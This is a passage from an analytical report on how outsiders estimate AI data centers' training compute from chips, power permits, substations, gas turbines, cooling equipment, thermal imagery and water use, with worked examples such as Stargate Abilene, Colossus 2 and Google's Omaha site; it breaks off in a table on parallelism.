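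The Rubin row is speculative for now. Nvidia (2026) announced on May 31 that production was ramping up, and The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* reported that systems were shipping to customers. An older or restricted chip can leave a large site with much less compute than its power suggests. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, China, has 169 MW of IT power and an estimated 213,000 H20s, equivalent to only 32,000 H100e in Globaia's copy of the data. Rubins using the same IT power could provide about 430,000 H100e.

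### How fast compute per watt is improving

The single-site record for power has been doubling every ten months, but the record for computing capacity has risen faster. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that it had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The two trends together imply a rate of improvement in compute per watt:

- compute grows by 2^(12/7) = 3.3 times a year
- power grows by 2^(12/10) = 2.3 times a year
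- compute per watt grows by 3.3 ÷ 2.3 = 1.4 times a year, which means it doubles in a little under two years

An estimate that assumes chips two years older than the real ones would therefore be too low by about half.

Rounding alone makes this figure uncertain. "Seven months" could mean anything from 6.5 to 7.5, and "ten" could mean 9.5 to 10.5, so the yearly gain could be anywhere between 1.26 and 1.63 times.

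The calculation also assumes that the same sites held both records. In November 2026 the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, led in IT power with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, but SpaceX's Colossus 2, which had 946 MW, led in compute. New Carlisle also had 26% more power than Stargate Abilene but 20% less compute. Amazon equips its sites with Trainium chips, and New Carlisle had 789 H100e per megawatt, only slightly more than the roughly 690 for a site full of H100s, which date from 2022.

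The two trends also aren't independent, because Epoch AI has no chip count for most sites and calculates their compute from power and an assumed chip efficiency. The gain of 1.4 times a year therefore partly reflects its assumptions about chips. Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the improvement in AI hardware at roughly 40% a year, and Pilz and colleagues found 1.34 times a year for leading AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. But they measured efficiency at 16 bits, in a period when 16-bit efficiency was still rising quickly. Applying 1.4 to 16-bit training on Nvidia's latest chips would overestimate the gain.

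### Guessing the chips from the owner and the date

Outsiders can rarely see which chips a building contains, but they often know who owns it and when it opened. Epoch AI combines this with its estimates of each company's chip purchases by type, and assumes that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. It infers that a Google data center that opened in early 2026 contains a mix of TPU v6e and v7, and that a Microsoft data center operating by the second quarter of 2025 contains B200s.

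Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows the method at work. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts it at 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power, with the power figure based partly on the cooling towers. The three buildings have 79 MW each:

| Building | Opened | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 505 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 49,000 | 615 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 110,000 | 1,394 |

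Epoch AI estimates that Building 3 has more compute than the other two buildings combined because it assumes that Google filled Building 3 with newer TPUs. In Globaia's copy of the data, the TPU v7 makes up 11% of the site's chips and provides half of its compute.

Nobody outside Google has confirmed that mix. The site would have 120,000 H100e if all of it were as efficient as Building 1, and 330,000 if all of it were as efficient as Building 3. Google could well have moved older chips into the new building or refitted the older buildings. At its site in Storey County, Nevada, the cooling and backup generators of an existing building grew by about 75 to 80% without any new construction, which suggests a new generation of hardware.

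Estimates for sites with the same power can differ widely depending on which chips are assumed. Google's data center in nearby Papillion also has 237 MW, but its buildings opened between 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI gives it only 101,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* gives a third 237 MW site 339,000 H100e. That is more than Omaha would have if all of it matched its newest building, even though the chips listed for Council Bluffs include older TPUs. The two estimates were made a month apart, so they can't rest on the same assumptions about chips.

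Epoch AI has also made large revisions to its estimates for individual sites. Its published figures for Omaha's first two buildings include 65,000, 108,000 and 88,000 H100e, the last two for the same 158 MW. In November 2026 it cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after changing the mix of chips, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW. A week earlier, it had cut the projected compute of a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, by 39% after naming Meta as the probable owner. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The range for compute should be wider when a site's chips are unknown.

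Projections are even less reliable. Epoch AI expects Omaha to reach 904,000 H100e in 2028 with two more buildings of 79 MW each. The last building would need about 5,100 H100e per megawatt, twice as much as Rubin provides. An earlier version of the dataset gave only 320,000 H100e for the same five buildings. The higher figure is far too high unless Google's next chips are that efficient, so it is a poor measure of how much compute 395 MW can support.

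### Why a limit must name a precision

A rule could limit either the rate at which a cluster calculates or the total arithmetic in a training run. The number format is decisive for a limit on the rate. Suppose the rule covered any cluster with a peak above 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Reaching that rate takes 40,000 B300s and 88 MW of IT power at 16 bits, 20,000 chips and 44 MW at 8 bits, or 6,700 chips and 15 MW at 4 bits. If the rule didn't state a precision, the owner of a 50 MW cluster could argue that it was well below the limit, while an inspector could argue that it was at more than three times the limit.

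A limit on total FLOP works differently, because the number of operations depends on the model and its data. A multiplication counts as one operation whether the numbers have 16 bits or four. The format changes how long the run takes and how much electricity it uses. In the 100 MW example, a run on Rubins would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 140 days at 16 bits and 32 days at 8 bits. Anyone estimating the total from power and time has to assume a precision, even if the rule doesn't mention one. A rule that counts only floating-point operations also leaves out any integer arithmetic.

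One alternative is to weight each operation by its number of bits. US export controls do this with a measure called total processing power, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by their bit length and uses the highest result. It counts one 8-bit operation as equal to two 4-bit ones, so switching from 8 to 4 bits doesn't change the score if the peak rate doubles. The B300 still scores higher at 4 bits because its peak rate is triple its 8-bit rate.

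Epoch AI uses this measure to compare Huawei's and Nvidia's production in H100-equivalents (H100e). A B300 counts as 3.4 H100s by this measure, but as 2.5 in Epoch AI's data on individual sites, which uses 8-bit rates. A limit expressed in H100e would need to specify which measure it uses.

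## What do grid connections, substations and on-site generators show?

An estimate of training compute cannot be more accurate than the megawatt figure it starts from. For most sites, that figure comes from the equipment that supplies the electricity and from documents developers file before installing it. These sources show how much power could reach a site, but not how much the site uses.

### Requests to the utility

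The first power figure for a site usually appears in a request for a grid connection, sometimes years before construction. The developer asks for a certain number of megawatts by a certain date, and the utility studies whether its network can supply them. The request normally covers everything the campus might eventually draw, including power for cooling, later phases and other tenants.

Adding up requests for grid connections is a poor way to predict how much computing capacity developers will build, because many requests never lead to any power use. A developer can ask several utilities to serve the same project and then build wherever power is available first. In late 2025, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had more than 200 gigawatts (GW) of requests from large customers, over twice its record peak demand.

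A utility's own construction plans are better evidence, but they also allow for growth. Potomac Edison planned a substation for a data center campus in Frederick, Maryland, that would supply up to 240 MW at first and could eventually supply 1,000 MW, according to Daily Energy Insider. Using the larger figure for the first phase would overestimate its power supply about fourfold.

Grid requests can also miss a site's power altogether. Epoch AI lists seven US sites in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, with over 9 GW of planned capacity. For three of them, totaling 5.4 GW, the only listed power source is on-site plants. Most such sites probably connect to the grid eventually, but until then a search of grid requests could miss more than half of the program's planned capacity.

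### Substations, transformers and lines

Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit of voltage times current. Multiplying by the power factor, usually a little below 1 for a data center, gives megawatts. JE Dunn's *Confidential Data Center Substation* describes a substation project for an unnamed client in Omaha, with transformers rated at 143 MVA each. At a power factor of 0.95, each can deliver 136 MW.

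Transformer ratings usually give a much tighter limit on a site's power than its supply lines do, because the lines can carry far more. A three-phase circuit carries √3 × voltage × current, so the 2,000-ampere circuit breakers on the Omaha site's 345-kilovolt (kV) supply could pass about 1,200 MVA, eight times the rating of one transformer. Each substation at the site also has two of these circuits, presumably so that one can fail without cutting off the site.

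Even a substation's total transformer rating can include spares. Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus that the developer Crusoe built for OpenAI, has a 1 GW substation with five main transformers. *Abilene Data Center Development*, by Mortenson, the contractor that built the substation, mentions a spare that stays in service. If four transformers can carry the full gigawatt and the fifth is the spare, adding up all five ratings would give 1.25 GW.

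A substation is also an unreliable guide to when the computers start. Mortenson began building a 200 MW substation at Abilene in May 2022, two years before Crusoe broke ground on the AI campus. The site's 1 GW substation was fully energized by March 10, 2026, so the two substations could supply about 1.2 GW. Six weeks later, a post by Oracle, which owns the chips, implied that only 200 MW of computing was operating. Epoch AI's *Changelog* converts this to about 300 MW of facility power, a quarter of what the substations could supply. Epoch AI had assumed twice as much was running and corrected its estimate.

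### Gas turbines

A developer that wants its own gas turbines normally needs an air permit, and the application often lists each machine's rating. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental regulator, received an application for the Abilene site seven months after Crusoe broke ground. The application in TCEQ's *Permit Number O4721* (2025) covers five 34.1 MW turbines for Building 1 and five 38 MW turbines for Building 2. A site drawing in the same file shows six of each, so two parts of one application can imply different capacities.

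The permit application assumes that every turbine could run all 8,760 hours of the year. But the permitted hours are a maximum, and Crusoe said it would use the turbines only for backup, according to The Texas Tribune. *Stargate Abilene*, by the energy-project tracker Cleanview, suggests that the turbines might provide the main supply at first and become backup once the full grid connection was ready. A thermal image in Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* showed one of the ten turbines running in late March. The image fits either account, because operators also run backup turbines to test them.

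Some generator permits are issued too quickly to give much warning. According to The Texas Tribune, one company applied on December 23 for a permit for 206 gas generators, totaling 519 MW, at a data center near San Antonio and had it by January 14. Floodlight reports that Texas allows data centers to start up many such generators without public notice.

Public summaries can also leave out the megawatts. Crusoe has applied to install more generators at Abilene, but TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* gives only tons of pollutants. A second TCEQ summary gives the yearly emissions of the five 34.1 MW turbines, which allows a rough conversion. The new plant would emit between 7 and 11 times as much of each pollutant. If it used similar machines for similar hours, its capacity would be 1.2 to 1.8 GW. Cleanview reports that Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines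 of that type, nearly 1 GW in total, without disclosing where they will go.

### Backup generators and batteries

Developers often size diesel generators to carry a data center's full load, so their combined rating can be a good estimate of peak facility power. Spare generators make the estimate too high. The estimate is increasingly likely to be too low at the largest AI sites, because many of them have much less backup capacity than load.

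Abilene is an extreme case because its diesel generators could supply only a small share of its load. The 2025 application lists 18 diesel generators with a total of 43.5 MW, about 15% of what the first two buildings need at Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW each. Some of these generators are only for restarting the turbines after a blackout. The Texas Tribune counts 62 diesel generators under the site's permits. At 2 to 3 MW each, they would supply 124 to 186 MW for a campus of nearly 1,200 MW. The gap exists because Crusoe chose gas instead of diesel for long-term backup, according to its *Impact Report 2024*.

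Batteries are rated by the power they can deliver and the energy they can store. A battery that can deliver 100 MW and store 200 megawatt-hours would let a site with a 100 MW grid connection run at 150 MW for four hours. The site would then have to recharge it, so a battery can raise a site's peak power above the connection's limit, but not its long-run average. The Abilene drawing reserves space for a future battery but gives neither rating.

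### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

Epoch AI made six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. Its methodology doesn't list the six values, so the table shows six estimates rebuilt from public documents. These can't match Epoch AI's set exactly, because Epoch AI also used the cooling equipment.

| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
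|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's figure for the campus | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| The two substations | (200 + 1,000 MW) ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| Crusoe's figure for the first two buildings | 206 MW ÷ 2 = 103 MW of IT power, × peak PUE of 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Number of chips | 50,000 B200s × 2.09 kW, × peak PUE of 1.4 | 146 MW |
| Turbines for Building 1 | 5 × 34.1 MW | 171 MW |
| Turbines for Building 2 | 5 × 38 MW | 190 MW |

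The turbine figures are the highest because they measure how much power Crusoe can generate, including spare capacity in case a turbine breaks down. With one turbine out of service in each group, the capacities drop to 136 and 152 MW. Turbines also produce less in hot weather, when cooling needs the most power. Epoch AI gives both buildings the same load, so the 19 MW difference between the two groups' full capacities probably comes from the turbine models.

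Crusoe describes its 206 MW as "data center capacity" without specifying whether that means IT or facility power. Fifty thousand B200s need about 104 MW of IT power, so the 103 MW per building must exclude cooling and losses. Treating it as facility power would make the estimate 30% too low.

The power estimate also depends on the PUE. Crusoe designs its data centers for an average PUE of 1.2 to 1.3, which would put each building at 124 to 134 MW. Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW implies a peak PUE of 1.43, which is plausible for a Texas site with air-cooled chillers.

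Four of the six estimates are within 3% of 147 MW, but they aren't independent. Crusoe supplied the campus total, the power of the first two buildings and the number of chips, and the substations' combined rating equals the campus total. In September 2026 an Oracle executive put six completed buildings at 618 MW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. That is exactly 103 MW each, so Oracle may have been repeating the design figure.

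Epoch AI judged the 200 MW substation sufficient for the first two buildings, but at 147 MW each they would need 294 MW at full load. Mortenson added a third bay to the substation in 2024, which may have raised its capacity, though Mortenson's account doesn't include a new rating. The turbines could also have supplied the difference, or the buildings may have run well below full load.

### Colossus 2 and power from across a state line

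xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi. Between August and December 2025, xAI installed and started 27 of them, according to the complaint that the NAACP (2026), a civil rights organization, filed in April. Earthjustice's *NAACP Threatens Lawsuit Over xAI’s Unpermitted Gas Turbines in Mississippi* puts their capacity at up to 495 MW. With a peak PUE of 1.4, that could support 354 MW of IT power, or roughly 170,000 B200s. Records of the site's grid connection would have missed all of this capacity, and so would a search of Tennessee's air permits.

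Mississippi's air permits would also have come late, because the state let xAI run turbines for up to 12 months without one, according to 512 Pixels' *xAI Receives Approval to Run Natural Gas Turbines in Southaven*. A public-records request revealed details of the longer-term plans. Environmental groups argue that federal law required permits from the start, while Memphis Flyer reports that the state regulator interprets the federal standards differently. The dispute affects outside estimates because its outcome determines whether a public document has to exist before the turbines start.

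In March 2026 Mississippi approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines. About 20 turbines were already powering Colossus 2, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. Oil & Gas Watch's *Elon Musk’s xAI plans massive power plant south of Memphis for supercomputer* (2026) reported that the draft permit allowed up to 1,240 MW. Adding the earlier 495 MW to that figure would be correct only if xAI keeps those turbines running alongside the new ones.

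The 1,240 MW plant will supply several xAI data centers in the area, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash* (2026), so its capacity isn't Colossus 2's load either. Yet Epoch AI's November estimate of 946 MW of IT power for Colossus 2 would require about 1,320 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, which is more than the plant could produce. Colossus 2 must be more efficient than that, draw power from elsewhere or run below its maximum.

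Connection records are more informative for a site that runs on grid power, such as Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana. That site passed 1 GW on grid power in March 2026, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*.

### What companies have to disclose

Governments in the United States and the European Union collect more information than they publish. Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers new loads of 75 MW or more. Developers must tell the utility about their backup generation and about any similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead them to change or withdraw this one. They must also pay at least $100,000 for an initial study. These requirements should reduce duplicate requests, but the disclosures go to the utility rather than the public.

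Federal action has focused mainly on who can connect to the grid and who pays. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider rules for connecting loads above 20 MW. In December FERC ordered PJM, the largest US grid operator, to write terms for data centers that share a site with a power plant. Neither measure would give outsiders a site's meter readings.

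The US Energy Information Administration's annual survey of utilities groups electricity sales by type of customer, so it doesn't show how much a single data center buys. The agency also publishes fuel use and output for individual power plants of 1 MW or more that connect to the grid. Those figures could reveal a lot about on-site turbines, but they wouldn't include a plant with no grid connection.

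The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation require data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report annually to a European database. They must report their installed IT power, total energy use and the energy used by IT equipment, which is almost exactly the data needed for the conversion to FLOP. But the public database shows only national and EU totals, and operators can leave trade secrets out of what they publish themselves.

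The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption and give this to the AI Office on request. European regulators could in principle compare a model's energy use with the reports from the data center where it was trained, but outsiders can't.

Customers' names are often confidential too. A Texas company has applied to build 3,428 gas engines, totaling up to 1,543 MW, for an undisclosed "third party" that is waiting for a grid connection, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *West Texas ranch could host over 3,400 gas-fired engines for power project* (2026). Companies can also disclose less as a project changes. When Crusoe amended its tax filings for the Goodnight data center in Texas, it added gas turbines and batteries but left out other project details, as New Project Media reported in *Crusoe adds natural gas,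 storage to Texas Panhandle energy mix*.

### From capacity to consumption

A site's sustained facility power can't exceed its grid connection plus the on-site generation that can run at the same time. For Abilene, that is 1,200 MW from the substations plus 360 MW from the turbines, or 1,560 MW. The eight buildings need only 1,176 MW at 147 MW each, so they set a tighter limit. If the turbines only replace grid power during outages, the supply limit is the larger of the two sources, 1,200 MW.

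These records would be the same if the site ran at half load. Running continuously at 1,176 MW, Abilene would use 847 gigawatt-hours in 30 days. At a 60% load factor, it would use 508. Electricity meters would show the difference if they covered the turbines as well as the grid connection.

Without turbine readings, gas deliveries can be used to estimate how much power a site generated. Crusoe reports that its earlier waste-gas power business used 10.4 billion cubic feet to generate about 1.3 terawatt-hours in 2024, or roughly 8,000 cubic feet per megawatt-hour. At that rate, Building 2's five turbines would burn 1.1 billion cubic feet in 30 days at full output. If the pipeline delivered only 500 million in that time, the turbines together averaged about 87 MW, enough for 60% of one building's maximum load. The exact ratio depends on the turbines and the gas, but even a rough fuel record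 reflects actual generation, while the permit gives only the maximum.

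## What do cooling equipment and waste heat show?

Power records can be confidential or out of date, but most large AI data centers release their heat through outdoor equipment that satellites can photograph. An Epoch AI researcher explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the organization concentrates on this equipment because it often has little other information about a site's power.

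### How the equipment works and looks

An air-cooled chiller has a compressor, so it can cool the building's water below the outdoor temperature. A dry cooler has only fans and coils that carry the warm coolant, so it works only when the outside air is cooler than the coolant. An air-cooled condenser is the outdoor part of a refrigeration system whose other parts are housed separately, often indoors.

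*Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images* (Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) describes a type of evaporative cooling tower in which warm water trickles through a plastic honeycomb while a fan pulls air up past it. The water that doesn't evaporate falls into a basin and recirculates. A closed-circuit tower keeps the coolant inside coils and sprays separate water over them.

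Evaporation lets a cooling tower remove far more heat per fan than it could by warming the air alone. The tower in that study, at a gas power plant, has twelve fans about 10 m across and removes 400 to 700 MW, or 0.4 to 0.7 MW per square meter of fan. Air leaves the tower at about 6 m per second. At that speed, air that warmed by 15 °C but picked up no moisture would carry only about 0.1 MW per square meter. A fan count is therefore of little use until the analyst knows what kind of equipment the fans belong to.

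| Equipment | Appearance from above |
|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | Rows of boxes, each with a grid of many small fans (24 per unit at Stargate Abilene) |
| Dry cooler or air-cooled condenser | Banks of fans over coils, easy to mistake for chillers or towers |
| Cooling tower | Large rectangular blocks with a few wide, round fan openings |
| Water-cooled chiller | Usually indoors, so only its cooling tower is visible |

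The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends a resolution of 50 cm or better for identifying a data center's main features. Identifying the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires about 30 cm or better.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI fitted its cooling model to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of products. The model predicts each unit's capacity from its type and from physical features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor area of the unit. The rest is simple:

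IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for batteries, transformers and lights, which also warm the building. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* attributes 60 to 80% of a data center's non-IT electricity to cooling, which leaves 20 to 40% for these other sources. At a peak PUE of 1.4, these sources would add 8 to 16% to the heat from the IT equipment, an overhead of 1.08 to 1.16.

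One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m across. The model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or 15 MW per fan. That is 0.63 MW per square meter, within the range of the power plant's tower. A permit document provides a second check, because it states that the towers can circulate 144,480 gallons of water per minute:

1. The industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one cooling tower ton, so the flow equals 48,160 tons.
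2. One such ton is 15,000 BTU per hour, or 4,396 watts.
3. 48,160 × 4,396 watts is 211.7 MW.

The two results differ by less than 1%, but the conversion assumes that the water cools by 5.6 °C (10 °F) in the tower. At the gas plant, the water cooled by between 6 and 11 °C while the flow stayed constant. If Omaha's water cooled by 11 °C, the same flow would remove about 420 MW. The permit therefore confirms the towers' nominal size but is weak evidence of how much heat they remove in practice.

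The discrepancy is larger at Omaha, which suggests that a good estimate of cooling capacity can still give a poor estimate of IT power. Epoch AI puts the building's IT power at 79 MW, only 38% of the towers' capacity. With an overhead of 1.1, the formula would give 191 MW. Part of the gap could be heat from chiller compressors, since the industry's figure of 15,000 BTU per hour consists of 12,000 from the building and 3,000 from the compressor. The building itself could then give off 168 MW. Spare towers and a margin for hot, humid days may explain the rest, or 79 MW may be too low.

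Cooling equipment also helps show when a site opened. Omaha's second building had three cooling towers in July 2024. Epoch AI counted the building as operational that November, when the towers looked newly finished.

### How accurate the model is

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, presumably including Omaha, and its estimates were almost exact. Where it could compare the model with another estimate, such as IT power calculated from a chip count, the model gave 77 to 118% of the reference value. These results somewhat overstate the model's accuracy. Its largest error was originally higher, and Epoch AI then tuned the model using the same reference data, so the results don't show how accurate it would be for an unfamiliar site.

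Errors can be larger according to the manufacturers' specifications, with a unit's real capacity ranging from half to twice the prediction depending on how the operator runs it. For example, a dry cooler's capacity is roughly proportional to the difference between the coolant and air temperatures. With coolant at 45 °C, it can remove about twice as much heat on a 25 °C day as on a 35 °C day.

Epoch AI's overall error factor of 1.4, which covers 80% of IT power estimates, corresponds to about 1.5 for a 90% interval if the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. This error matters a lot when estimating installed compute but little for a single training run, where the share of chip time is still the largest unknown. If the earlier 100 MW example had started from a cooling-based estimate of IT power, its combined error factor would have risen only from 5.9 to 6.2 on the low side and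 from 2.7 to 2.9 on the high side.

xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has both towers and air-cooled chillers. Estimates from its cooling equipment range from about 200 to 500 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists, while the published capacity is 300 MW. The Federation considers this broadly consistent, but a range that wide would hardly distinguish a site from one twice its size.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, but the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI caught the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a threefold error at a smaller site might have looked reasonable.

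The model currently doesn't cover buildings with no obvious fans outside, such as Amazon's standard data centers. One of these can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, and 50,000 Trainium2s would need about 44 MW of IT power. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks get denser.

Warmer coolant will complicate the method further. Nvidia designed Rubin to accept water at up to 45 °C, which outdoor air can often cool without a chiller. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulates cooling systems in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. It estimates that dry coolers alone would be enough for at least 99.5% of the year on 77% of the world's land with 45 °C water, and in every climate zone with 49 °C water. An analyst would then have to guess the coolant temperature, because photographs don't show it. The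 usual PUE assumptions could also become outdated, because the simulated annual PUE was as low as 1.07, compared with Epoch AI's default peak values of 1.2 and 1.4.

Even a perfect inventory of cooling equipment would give only the site's capacity. A satellite image can sometimes show whether fans are turning, as at Huawei's Horinger site, but not how much heat they are removing.

### Thermal images

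Thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that every surface gives off, so they can show whether equipment is warm. Free satellite data are too coarse to show much of a data center. The ECOSTRESS sensor on the International Space Station has 70 m pixels and returns every three to five days at varying times of day, according to NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026). Landsat records 100 m pixels every 16 days, according to *HeatMat* (2026). One of Omaha's fans would cover half a percent of an ECOSTRESS pixel, so its heat would blend with the heat from surrounding roofs and pavement.

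Commercial images are much sharper. SatVu sells thermal satellite images with a resolution of 3.5 m, at which the same fan would cover about two pixels. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) claims that these images can show when a data center starts operating, often days or weeks before any announcement. Its main example is a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the image distinguishes active from dormant sections and that a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day.

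The claim about active sections is plausible, but SatVu offers no comparison with metered power to support it. It also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", which a thermal satellite can't provide because clouds block infrared. SatVu published the Rockdale image in January 2026, before launching its HotSat-2 satellite on March 30, so the image doesn't show how well that satellite works.

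Aircraft and drones can film a site from below the clouds and at close range. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone footage to check whether a site is operating and to identify its cooling equipment. Most of the public examples involve xAI's gas turbines. In April 2025, thermal images from a flight over Memphis showed 33 of 35 turbines giving off heat, according to Gas Outlook. In late January 2026, a drone filmed xAI's turbines at Southaven for Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*. xAI had 27 turbines there, and DroneXL (2026) reported that at least 15 were on. Fifteen turbines of average size for that site could generate up to 275 MW, but the footage doesn't rule out a much lower output, because a turbine at part load is also hot.

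### Why heat is hard to measure from a distance

A thermal image records the temperature of the surfaces visible to the sensor. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) explains that surface temperature is a different quantity from the temperature of the nearby air. Most of a data center's heat leaves in moving air, so its heat output depends on both temperature and airflow. If the fans on a dry cooler move twice as much air, the same amount of heat warms that air by half as much, so the busier of two sites could look cooler.

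The sun adds to the problem by heating roofs and pavement with up to about 1,000 watts per square meter. Fortune (2026) covered a preprint that found land surfaces around more than 6,000 data centers had warmed by an average of about 2 °C, with effects up to 10 km away. The Uptime Institute (2026), a data center advisory organization, objects that the sites' heat could not account for such abrupt increases. Arithmetic supports the objection at the larger distances, since 100 MW spread over a circle with a 10 km radius is 0.3 watts per square meter. New buildings and asphalt are a likelier cause of much of the warming, so a warm patch on a satellite map doesn't prove that computers are running.

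US intelligence agencies have worked on the problem for longer, because plants suspected of making weapons materials often use cooling towers. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes software that calculates a tower's heat output from the temperature of its exhaust air. The user also has to know or estimate the weather and the water flow. Sensors usually can't separate the fan opening from the rest of the tower, and the opening is hidden entirely from angles of more than about 45 degrees off vertical. The model assumes a late-night image, which avoids direct sunlight. Even then, the apparent temperature has to be corrected for the tower's shape and materials, the vapor above it and the atmosphere. *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (Montanaro, 2009) covers these corrections.

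Aleman and Garrett tested the software against real towers at the Savannah River Site, a US government nuclear complex. With the fans on at one tower, the water cooled by an average of 3.18 °C and the model predicted 3.17 °C. The typical error for a single reading was 0.75 °C, about a quarter of the average. With the fans off, the typical error was 0.72 °C, nearly as large as the average drop of 0.81 °C. This matters because the suspect sites often ran far below their design load, with warm water circulating and the fans off. The tests used instruments at the towers, so they left out the additional error of reading a temperature from a satellite image.

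Estimating heat output from visible plumes of condensed water has been tested more publicly. Sobecki and colleagues placed eight cameras around the power plant's tower and measured the volume of 289 plumes. They then calculated how much heat would produce a plume of each size in that day's weather. The average estimate was within 6 to 12% of the true heat output, depending on the weather data they used.

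Individual estimates were much worse. Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont (2024), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels*, report errors of up to 118% from the same physical model, which explained only 36% of the variation in heat output. The plumes varied about 250-fold in volume while the plant's heat output varied less than twofold, so the weather affected plume size far more than heat output did. Someone who guessed 550 MW every time would never have been wrong by more than 38%. A neural network explained over 95% of the variation, but its inputs included the plant's own operating data, which an outsider wouldn't have for an unfamiliar data center. Many AI sites also have no evaporative towers, so they produce no such plumes.

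Changes at a single site are easier to detect. In *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*, infrared images showed the peak temperature of a nuclear plant's plume falling as one reactor shut down. Repeated images of an AI site might show a data hall starting up or going idle, without measuring how much power it uses.

### Water use

Evaporating a liter of water absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, so a tower that worked entirely by evaporation would need roughly 1.5 liters per kWh. Zhang and colleagues calculate that real towers use between 0.38 and 2.63 liters per kWh of IT energy, depending on the climate and the coolant temperature. Cool air removes some heat without evaporation, and dry coolers use no water.

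The operator's settings also have a large effect on water use. If the towers start spraying whenever the outdoor temperature is above 1 °C, median water use across climates and coolant temperatures is 1.21 liters per kWh. With the threshold at 20 °C it drops to 0.37, and at 30 °C to 0.03. Low water use may therefore mean that a data center is idle, or that it is busy with its sprays off.

Zhang and colleagues note that Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million gallons of water in 2021, 29% of the city's total. At 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kWh, that corresponds to an average IT load of 58 to 404 MW. Local weather data would narrow the range, but the estimate would still be far less precise than an electricity meter reading.

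Monthly water figures could in principle show when a site was busy. A group of data centers in Iowa used 6% of its district's water in one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there. But hot weather also increases evaporation, so a single month's figure can't show how much of the water use came from training.

The circulation rate in a permit can be mistaken for water consumption. Omaha's 144,480 gallons per minute is the flow through the towers, and most of that water is recirculated. Removing 211.7 MW of heat by evaporation alone would consume about 1,400 gallons per minute, roughly 1% of that flow.

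Water records are more useful for checking the type of cooling. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) cites a Wisconsin Public Radio report that Microsoft's data centers would use up to 8.4 million gallons a year. Even at the lowest rate that Zhang and colleagues calculate, a 1.5 GW site with evaporative towers would need 1.3 billion gallons a year at full load, so this comparison alone would have ruled out towers at Fairwater.

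## What does cluster networking show about training capacity?

Power and cooling equipment can show how many chips a site can run, but those chips can train one model only if a network lets them work together. If the network is too slow, a large site is effectively several smaller clusters. A fast enough network can even make sites hundreds of kilometers apart act as a single cluster. SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to its other sites, even though it owned all the chips.

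### How developers split a training run

A frontier model is too big for one chip's memory, so developers spread it over many chips, usually in several of these ways at once:

| Type of parallelism | What each chip or group holds | What it sends, and how often | Links it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A full copy of the model and its own portion of the data | Gradients (the calculated change for each parameter), once per step | Tolerates slow, long links best |
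| Pipeline | Several consecutive layers of the model | The layers' outputs, many times per step | Fairly fast |
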